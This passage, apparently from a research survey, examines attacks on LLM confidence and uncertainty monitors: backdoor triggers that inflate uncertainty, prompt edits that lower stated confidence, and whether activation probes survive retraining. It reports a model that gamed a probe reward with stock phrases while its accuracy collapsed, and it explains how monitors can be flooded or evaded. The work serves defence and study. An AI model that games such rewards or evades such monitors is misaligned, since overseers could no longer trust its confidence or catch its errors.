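where $w$ is the share of pairs with the same text. A score computed only from the text would be immune to this attack, since the text never changes. But it would give every "yes" the same score, so $A_{\text{same}}$ would be 0.5, and on yes-or-no questions about half of the pairs are of this kind. Only one of 84 combinations of signal, model and dataset stayed above chance, and its AUROC was 0.52.

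### A trigger hidden in the weights

In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in four language models (Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-34B). When the trigger is present, the model spreads its probability more evenly over the options, but its most likely answer stays the same. Without the trigger, its accuracy is close to the original model's, so a test on ordinary questions would not reveal the backdoor. They used 2,000 multiple-choice questions. They describe the training data as poisoned, but their attacker also controls how the model is fine-tuned, which someone who only supplied data could not do.

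On questions about summaries, which were not part of the fine-tuning, the simplest trigger raised uncertainty in 100% of cases for three models and 97.2% for Yi. It also carried over to medical exam questions, although the rate fell to 57.2% for Mistral.

These rates make the attack look more precise than it is, because any rise in entropy counts as a success. An increase from 0.50 to 0.51 bits would count, though it is unlikely to change whether a monitor flags the answer. A harmless rewording that raised entropy as often as it lowered it would also succeed about half the time, so 57.2% is weak evidence of an effect. Zeng and colleagues tested only attacks that raise uncertainty, which overload reviewers, and used only multiple-choice questions.

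Three defences were tested on Mistral. Further fine-tuning on 2,000 clean examples left the attack's success rate at 100%, and removing suspicious words from the input left it at 98%. Pruning the model by setting the smallest 20% of its weights to zero lowered the rate to 76.8%. Because the baseline is near 50%, pruning removed about half of the attack's effect, but a developer would have to check how it changes the model's accuracy.

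### Attacks on stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to lower the confidence that a model writes beside its answer. Their attacks see only the model's output. They used 200 questions from each of three datasets (medical exams, popular misconceptions and questions that need several steps of reasoning) and asked for confidence in four ways. These are averages, with drops in percentage points:

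| What the attacker changed | Model | Drop in confidence | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the question | Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 7.6 | 42% | 74% |
| Words in the question | Llama-3-70B | 4.7 | 27% | 62% |
| Words in the question | GPT-4o | 4.8 | 13% | 33% |
| Text added to the system prompt | Llama-3-8B | 10.3 | 56% | 62% |
| Text added to the system prompt | GPT-3.5 | 1.6 | 7% | 26% |
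| Random words added, as a control | Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 45% | 62% |
| Random words added, as a control | GPT-3.5 | 0.8 | 6% | 21% |

The answers changed often, but random words changed almost as many as the chosen text did, so most of those changes are weak evidence of the attack's effect. When Obadinma and Zhu allowed only edits to the question that kept the answer the same, confidence still fell by 9.2 points on Llama-3-8B and 5.0 on GPT-3.5, nearly as much as without the restriction.

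Altering the question lowered confidence in 42.5% of cases, by 17.6 points on average. A fall of this size may not change a monitor's decision, since an answer that drops from 90% to 72% still clears a threshold of 65%. The risk is greater when the model rates each step of its reasoning, because its confidence then often starts near 60%. Lower confidence can also make an overconfident model look better calibrated. In one test, an attack reduced Llama-3-70B's expected calibration error from 0.300 to 0.187.

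Obadinma and Zhu did not try to raise confidence, since it was already high, and another of their results suggests that an attacker may not need to. On a sentiment test, inputs altered only to cause mistakes made models less accurate, but stated confidence fell by at most 5%. Obadinma and Zhu count this as robustness, but a monitor relies on confidence falling when answers get worse. Similarly, removing most of the words from a question changed average confidence by less than 15%.

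The larger models in these tests were about as easy to shift as GPT-3.5, but none of the studies tested attacks on a 2026 flagship model. The strongest results were on images and also required access to the model's weights.

### Filters and rewording

Obadinma and Zhu tested defences against attacks that add text to the system prompt, mostly using a more fluent version of that text. On Llama-3-8B, a filter that rejects improbable text caught 86% to 100% of the crude version and rejected no clean prompts. It caught 0% to 75% of the fluent version, depending on the dataset and the prompting method. GPT-4, when asked to look for signs of manipulation, caught at most 24% of the attacks on GPT-3.5 and wrongly flagged up to 19% of clean prompts.

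They also tried rewriting the system prompt with another model, and averaging the confidence over five copies with random changes to the characters. They judged both largely ineffective because both changed the confidence on clean prompts too. A developer could allow for that by setting the threshold with the defence switched on. The fairer comparison is then between attacked and clean prompts that have both gone through the defence. The remaining drops in confidence, calculated from their results in points, are:

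| | No defence | Rewriting | Averaging over altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.9 | 8.7 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.7 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

Averaging halved the effect on both models. Rewriting reduced the effect on GPT-3.5 but increased it on Llama, largely because of one combination of dataset and question format. These figures describe average confidence, so they don't show whether either defence restores the ranking of right and wrong answers by confidence.

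*Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes to change the model instead. It adds a training penalty equal to the average of

$$\max\big(0,\;S(x)-\lambda H(x)\big)$$

where $S(x)$ measures how much small changes to the input sway the model, $H(x)$ is its entropy and $\lambda$ sets the balance. A model can avoid the penalty by becoming steadier or by being less sure where it is easily swayed. The second route makes fragile errors easier to flag, but it does nothing to stop an attacker who wants good answers to look doubtful.

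### Guarantees under small changes

A filter can fail against the next attack, whereas a certificate covers every change up to a given size. As Khanmohammadi and colleagues explain, certified methods bound how far a class probability can move near an input. One such method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to an image many times and averages the confidence in a given answer. If the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, a change of total length $\varepsilon$ can raise an average confidence of $c$ to at most

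$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(c)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\varepsilon$ half as large as $\sigma$, a confidence of 0.65 can rise to 0.81. A monitor that raises its threshold from 0.65 to 0.81 will therefore never release an answer whose clean confidence was below 0.65. The price is that it also flags every honest answer in between, and needs many runs of the model for each question.

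The same bound limits the damage to calibration. If an attack can't change the answer and can move each confidence only between a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$, the Brier penalty is at most $(1-l)^2$ for a right answer and $u^2$ for a wrong one. Averaging these maximums over all the answers gives a certified worst-case Brier score. Obadinma and Zhu cite work by Emde and colleagues that uses guarantees of this general kind to study confidence attacks.

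A guarantee on the ranking is harder to get, because an attacker can lower the confidence in right answers and raise it in wrong ones. If the hospital's bell curves describe $\Phi^{-1}(c)$, each with a standard deviation of 1, the same $\varepsilon$ reduces the guaranteed AUROC from 0.80 to 0.55. Khanmohammadi and colleagues know of no method that certifies that confidence will still separate right answers from wrong ones when the answer is held fixed. They tested their own sufficient condition on seven signals, and none met it.

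Conformal prediction offers a different promise. It returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A simple version includes every option whose probability reaches a cut-off $q$, chosen on labelled questions. An attack can push the right option below the cut-off. If no allowed change can lower an option's probability by more than $\delta$, a robust version uses $q-\delta$ instead, because

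$$p(\tilde x,y)\ge p(x,y)-\delta\ge q-\delta$$

for every right answer $y$ that was in the set before the attack, with $\tilde x$ the altered input. Suppose $q$ is 0.30 and $\delta$ is 0.15. A question with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04 then gets a set of two answers instead of one. If the monitor escalates whenever the set holds more than one answer, it now escalates this question even when nobody has attacked it.

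This guarantee doesn't prevent flooding. Zeng and colleagues also measured uncertainty by the size of conformal sets, and their trigger made the sets larger. A set containing every option always includes the right one, but it leaves the whole decision to the reviewer. A bound on small input changes also doesn't limit what a poisoned model does when its trigger is present, because the labelled questions used to set the cut-off don't contain the trigger.

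### Cross-checking several signals

If an attack changes one confidence signal but not another, a monitor could detect it by checking whether the two disagree, but only if they normally agree. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares such signals in Qwen2.5-14B with no attacker present. The model's stated confidence rose with token probability in 15 of 16 combinations of task and prompt. Its link to low entropy was weaker, and stated confidence often rose as entropy rose. An alarm that compared stated confidence with entropy would therefore often go off without an attack. Obadinma and Zhu found only weak correlations between Llama-3-8B's stated confidence and its token probabilities even before their attacks.

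An attack on one confidence signal can also degrade another from the same network. Galil and El-Yaniv tested SelectiveNet, a classifier with a separate output trained to decide which images to reject. An attack on that output raised the error rate among accepted images from 0.67% to 7.72%. An attack on the class probabilities, which the rejection decision doesn't use, raised it to 8.29%.

Combining signals can still help against ordinary attacks. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined entropy, other uncertainty measures and geometric features, which worked better than any one of them alone and reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 62%. But those attacks tried to change the model's answers, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an attacker targeted the combined score.

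Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that a separate verifier stayed reliable when the attacker had no access to it. It became less reliable once the attacker could query it, and it failed as completely as the internal signals when the attacker had full access to its weights. A developer who relies on a verifier should therefore keep its scores private and avoid using a model that an attacker could download.

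The most direct check is to have a person mark a random sample of the answers that the monitor releases in use. In the hospital, about 50 marked answers would usually be enough to notice that the error rate had risen from 10% to 24%. Detecting the attack that lifts only 20 errors would take more than 1,200 marked answers.

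## Do signals read from a model's activations last longer than its stated confidence?

A model's stated confidence is part of the text that training rewards, so a reward that penalizes hedging acts on it directly. A probe reads the model's activations, which ordinary rewards don't score, so it may still find errors after training has made stated confidence useless as a warning. In small models, probes have mostly done so, although they often need a new threshold or a refit, and they can fail badly when a developer uses them as the reward.

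### How an error probe works

To build an error probe, a developer collects a model's answers, stores the activations at a fixed layer and position, labels each answer right or wrong, and fits a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. Running the probe adds almost no computation, because the model computes its activations anyway.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a linear probe without correctness labels. For each question, they stored the activations from one answer, then sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. They split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups and trained the probe to predict the group from the stored activations. Its AUROC was between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Probing also worked at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything.

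These probes found wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness when the questions came from familiar datasets. On new datasets, their AUROC was 2 to 11 points higher on average. Sampling ten answers still worked better, but it took roughly ten times the compute. Like semantic entropy, the probes miss wrong answers that a model repeats every time.

A more recent probe, from Obeso and colleagues, flags made-up names, dates and citations. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B it had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. Training small add-on weights inside the model together with the probe raised the AUROC to 0.90. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported items, this jointly trained version caught 72% of the made-up ones. The probe was trained on factual answers, but it also reached 0.86 on mathematics problems. Its advantage is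 smaller on short answers. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama on TriviaQA, plain token entropy had a higher AUROC (0.94) than the linear probe (0.92).

Probes also tend to beat stated confidence in models that have finished training. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a probe did better on every measure when both signals judged the same reasoning. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model that predicts events was right only 70% of the time when it stated a probability of 0.93. The ECE of its stated probabilities was 0.093, compared with 0.044 for a probe. Part of such a gap arises because fitting a probe on labelled answers also calibrates it. Stated confidence could be recalibrated on the same data, so a higher AUROC is better evidence for the probe than a lower ECE.

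### What training can do to a probe

Preference training and RLVR reward the text a model writes. Dropping "I'm not sure" may increase a model's reward, but erasing the internal state behind the phrase adds no further reward, and the model may need that state to choose its answer. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the direction in activation space that tracks accuracy is almost at right angles to the one that tracks stated confidence, with a cosine below 0.04. Training could therefore change one without changing the other.

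That geometry is weak evidence, though, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles. Even probes for the same property can point in quite different directions. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) trained ten toxicity probes on different samples from one dataset, and the average cosine similarity between them was only 0.25.

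The argument against durability is that the same weights produce both the words and the activations. If training changes an activation vector by $\Delta\mathbf h$, the score of a linear probe with weights $\mathbf w$ changes by

$$\mathbf w^{\top}\Delta\mathbf h$$

even though nobody trained on the probe. If this amount is the same for every answer, the ranking survives and the developer only needs a new threshold. The difference between right and wrong answers may instead turn to point in a new direction, in which case the old probe gets worse but a refitted one can recover. If the difference disappears, no linear probe will find it.

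In a simple model, the activations of right and wrong answers form two round clouds of equal width, and the probe starts with an AUROC of 0.87. If the line between their centers turns by an angle $\theta$, the old probe's AUROC becomes $\Phi(1.13\cos\theta)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. It falls to 0.79 at 45 degrees, 0.71 at 60 and 0.5 at 90, while a refitted probe stays at 0.87.

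### Probes before and after training

In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tested how well a probe detects a model's errors before and after reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on the number puzzle Countdown, rewarding correct solutions, and applied the probe to the model's activations at the end of its reasoning. A probe fitted before this training had an AUROC of 0.912. On the trained model, the same probe reached 0.953, and a newly fitted one reached 0.982. Training on outputs therefore made errors easier to detect, and refitting the probe raised the AUROC by only 0.03.

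Probes fitted at words where the model declares success, such as "Perfect" and "this works", gave a less favourable result, falling from 0.887 to 0.852. Countdown is also an easy case because a model can check its arithmetic while it reasons, whereas it has no such way to check a half-remembered date. The probe may simply be detecting the result of the arithmetic check.

In some runs reported in *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), a probe on a model's activations stayed informative after the model's stated verdicts had become nearly useless. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge whether a conclusion follows from a list of facts and rules. The model got some reward for answering "derivable" even without a valid proof, and in those runs it came to give that answer almost every time. A linear probe fitted before this training could still tell which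 conclusions really followed, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99, although its old cut-off no longer worked well. Because the model nearly always answered "derivable", the probe could also tell when that answer was wrong. But the model had learned to work out these conclusions before it learned to answer "derivable" regardless, and a probe can't recover a fact the model never knew.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) also found that the direction representing truthfulness was very similar in base models and their post-trained versions, while the direction for refusing requests was not.

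Safety probes have been less durable. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and requests that a model should refuse, using two open models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Duan then froze the probes and updated the models. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases after quantization, which stores weights with less precision, but in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning. In 14% of the fine-tuning cases, it ended below 0.70. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast between quantization and fine-tuning on refusals.

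These losses varied by property, with large drops in 57% of cases for personal-data probes and 8% for refusal probes. Duan suggests that narrow properties are easier to displace than broad ones but didn't test error probes, so it is unclear how well they would hold up. New probes fitted on the updated activations regained a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so most of the information had moved rather than disappeared.

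### Training against a probe

None of these experiments used the probe in training, but Wehner and Fritz tested what happens when it is used. They asked Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, to respond to toxic online comments. A separate text classifier labelled the responses, and each probe learned to predict the label from the average activation in one layer.

They then used the probes in two ways. For preference optimization, the model wrote five responses to each comment, and the probe chose the least toxic as preferred and the most toxic as rejected. DPO then trained on these pairs. For supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to predict the toxic comments themselves, with an added penalty:

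$$L=L_{\text{text}}+\lambda\,p_{\text{probe}}(\mathbf h)$$

Here $p_{\text{probe}}(\mathbf h)$ is the probe's estimate that the activations are toxic. The training signal passes through the probe, so the model can lower its loss just by changing the activations that the probe reads.

Each method used either one probe or ten. After training, Wehner and Fritz tested the probes used in training, held-out probes, and probes retrained on the trained model's activations. The DPO baseline used a text classifier to choose the pairs, and the fine-tuning baseline had no penalty.

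| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

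The original model gave toxic responses 22% to 23% of the time. DPO with a probe lowered that rate and left toxicity easy to detect, even for the probe that had chosen the training pairs. The penalty lowered the AUROC of the probe it used to 0.942, compared with 0.974 without a penalty, but a retrained probe reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think that fine-tuning mostly lowered all the scores while keeping their order, so that a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

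The paper reports, as a surprise, that DPO preserved detection better when a probe chose the preference pairs than when a text classifier did. It suggests that the model keeps the features that separate preferred from rejected responses. However, the probe chose the pairs before training began, and the DPO loss depends only on the text, so training didn't reward hiding toxicity from the probe. That is enough to explain why the probe kept working. It doesn't explain why the classifier version did worse, but chance might. Each result comes from one run, and if the AUROCs come from the 100 test prompts used to measure toxicity, the classifier version had only about 11 toxic responses to detect, and the standard error would be 0.07 to 0.09.

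For the same reason, the gain from ten probes under DPO is uncertain. Under fine-tuning, using ten probes gave no benefit on held-out probes. Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary if the developer can retrain a probe. Other research found that models can sometimes learn to evade activation monitors when trained against them.

These toxicity results could overstate how well uncertainty monitors would hold up. A model has to represent something about insults to write one, so it can't easily lose that representation while the behaviour continues, but it can write a wrong date without representing that the date is wrong. Toxicity is also visible in the text, so a classifier can label as many new responses as a developer wants, whereas labelling an error requires knowing the answer.

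### Error probes as rewards

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, used probes on the model's activations to train Gemma-3-12B to correct its own factual errors. One probe finds the factual claims in a long answer, and another estimates whether each claim is made up. The second probe had an AUROC of 0.94 before training. When it flags a claim, the model keeps, retracts or corrects it. Two more probes grade the retractions and corrections, and their scores become the reward.

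During training, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text, so the new model could raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing its activations. A language model also judged whether each response was readable and on topic, and the reward was the product of these grades and the probe's score. When it chose the best of 32 corrections each time, the full system reduced made-up claims by 58%. Only 10 of those points came from the model making fewer errors in the first place. Most of the rest came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which also made later claims more accurate.

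The detection probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. At a fixed threshold, 85% to 88% of the claims they flagged were made up, and they caught 56% to 61% of all made-up claims. The earlier AUROC of 0.94 came from an easier test in which the claims were already marked out, so it can't be compared with these figures, and the size of any loss is unknown. The reward probes picked equally successful corrections whether they read the original model's activations or the trained model's.

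Goodfire's own account, *Features as Rewards*, concludes that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The experiment didn't really test this, because the frozen copy removed any reward for changing representations. The detection probes also weren't used as the reward, so the results show only that they still worked after training on a related signal.

Reading the probe from a separate copy of the model doesn't prevent the model from learning to write text that fools the probe, just as models learned to exploit a frozen self-certainty scorer. Yeung and Ramaswamy used their Countdown probe as the only reward and read it from a copy reloaded from the latest checkpoint each round. In one run, the average score rose to 0.99 while accuracy fell from 29% to 7%. The model had learned to write phrases like "Let me analyze this step by step", which had often accompanied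 correct solutions in the probe's training data. When scores average 0.99, at most 3% of answers can score below the hospital's threshold of 0.65, so a monitor using that threshold would have released nearly every error.

The same probe was useful when it didn't supply the reward. Choosing the answer it scored highest out of 16 raised accuracy from 55% to 67%. Multiplying the probe's score by an exact checker's grade prevented the collapse, but that requires an answer key. In Goodfire's system, the extra grades for readability and relevance may have blocked similar tricks.

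### What a retrained probe needs

If training has only moved the activations, a developer may be able to repair a probe without labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the mapped activations. In all 111 damaged cases tested, this recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70. The personal-data probes returned almost exactly to their original level.

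Such a map restores only what the probe learned from the old labels. If the new model makes a kind of error that the old one didn't, the old labels contain no examples of it, and testing whether the probe catches it requires new labels. Semantic entropy probes can get new targets without an answer key, because those targets are computed from the model's own samples. But if training has sharpened the model until its samples for each prompt all agree, the targets are all the same and can't be used to train a new probe.

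Retraining an error probe therefore requires fresh labels on the new model's answers, and those labels limit what the probe can learn. Obeso and colleagues checked their labelling system by planting errors in text based on Wikipedia. It caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Random labelling mistakes mostly add noise, but if the system consistently marks one type of falsehood as correct, the probe learns to do the same, and a test with labels from the same source won't reveal the problem. In the hospital, a pharmacist can label a wrong dose by looking it up, but can't label a wrong prediction about a drug interaction that nobody has studied. The probe will flag that prediction only if the model's activations resemble those for errors the pharmacist could recognize.
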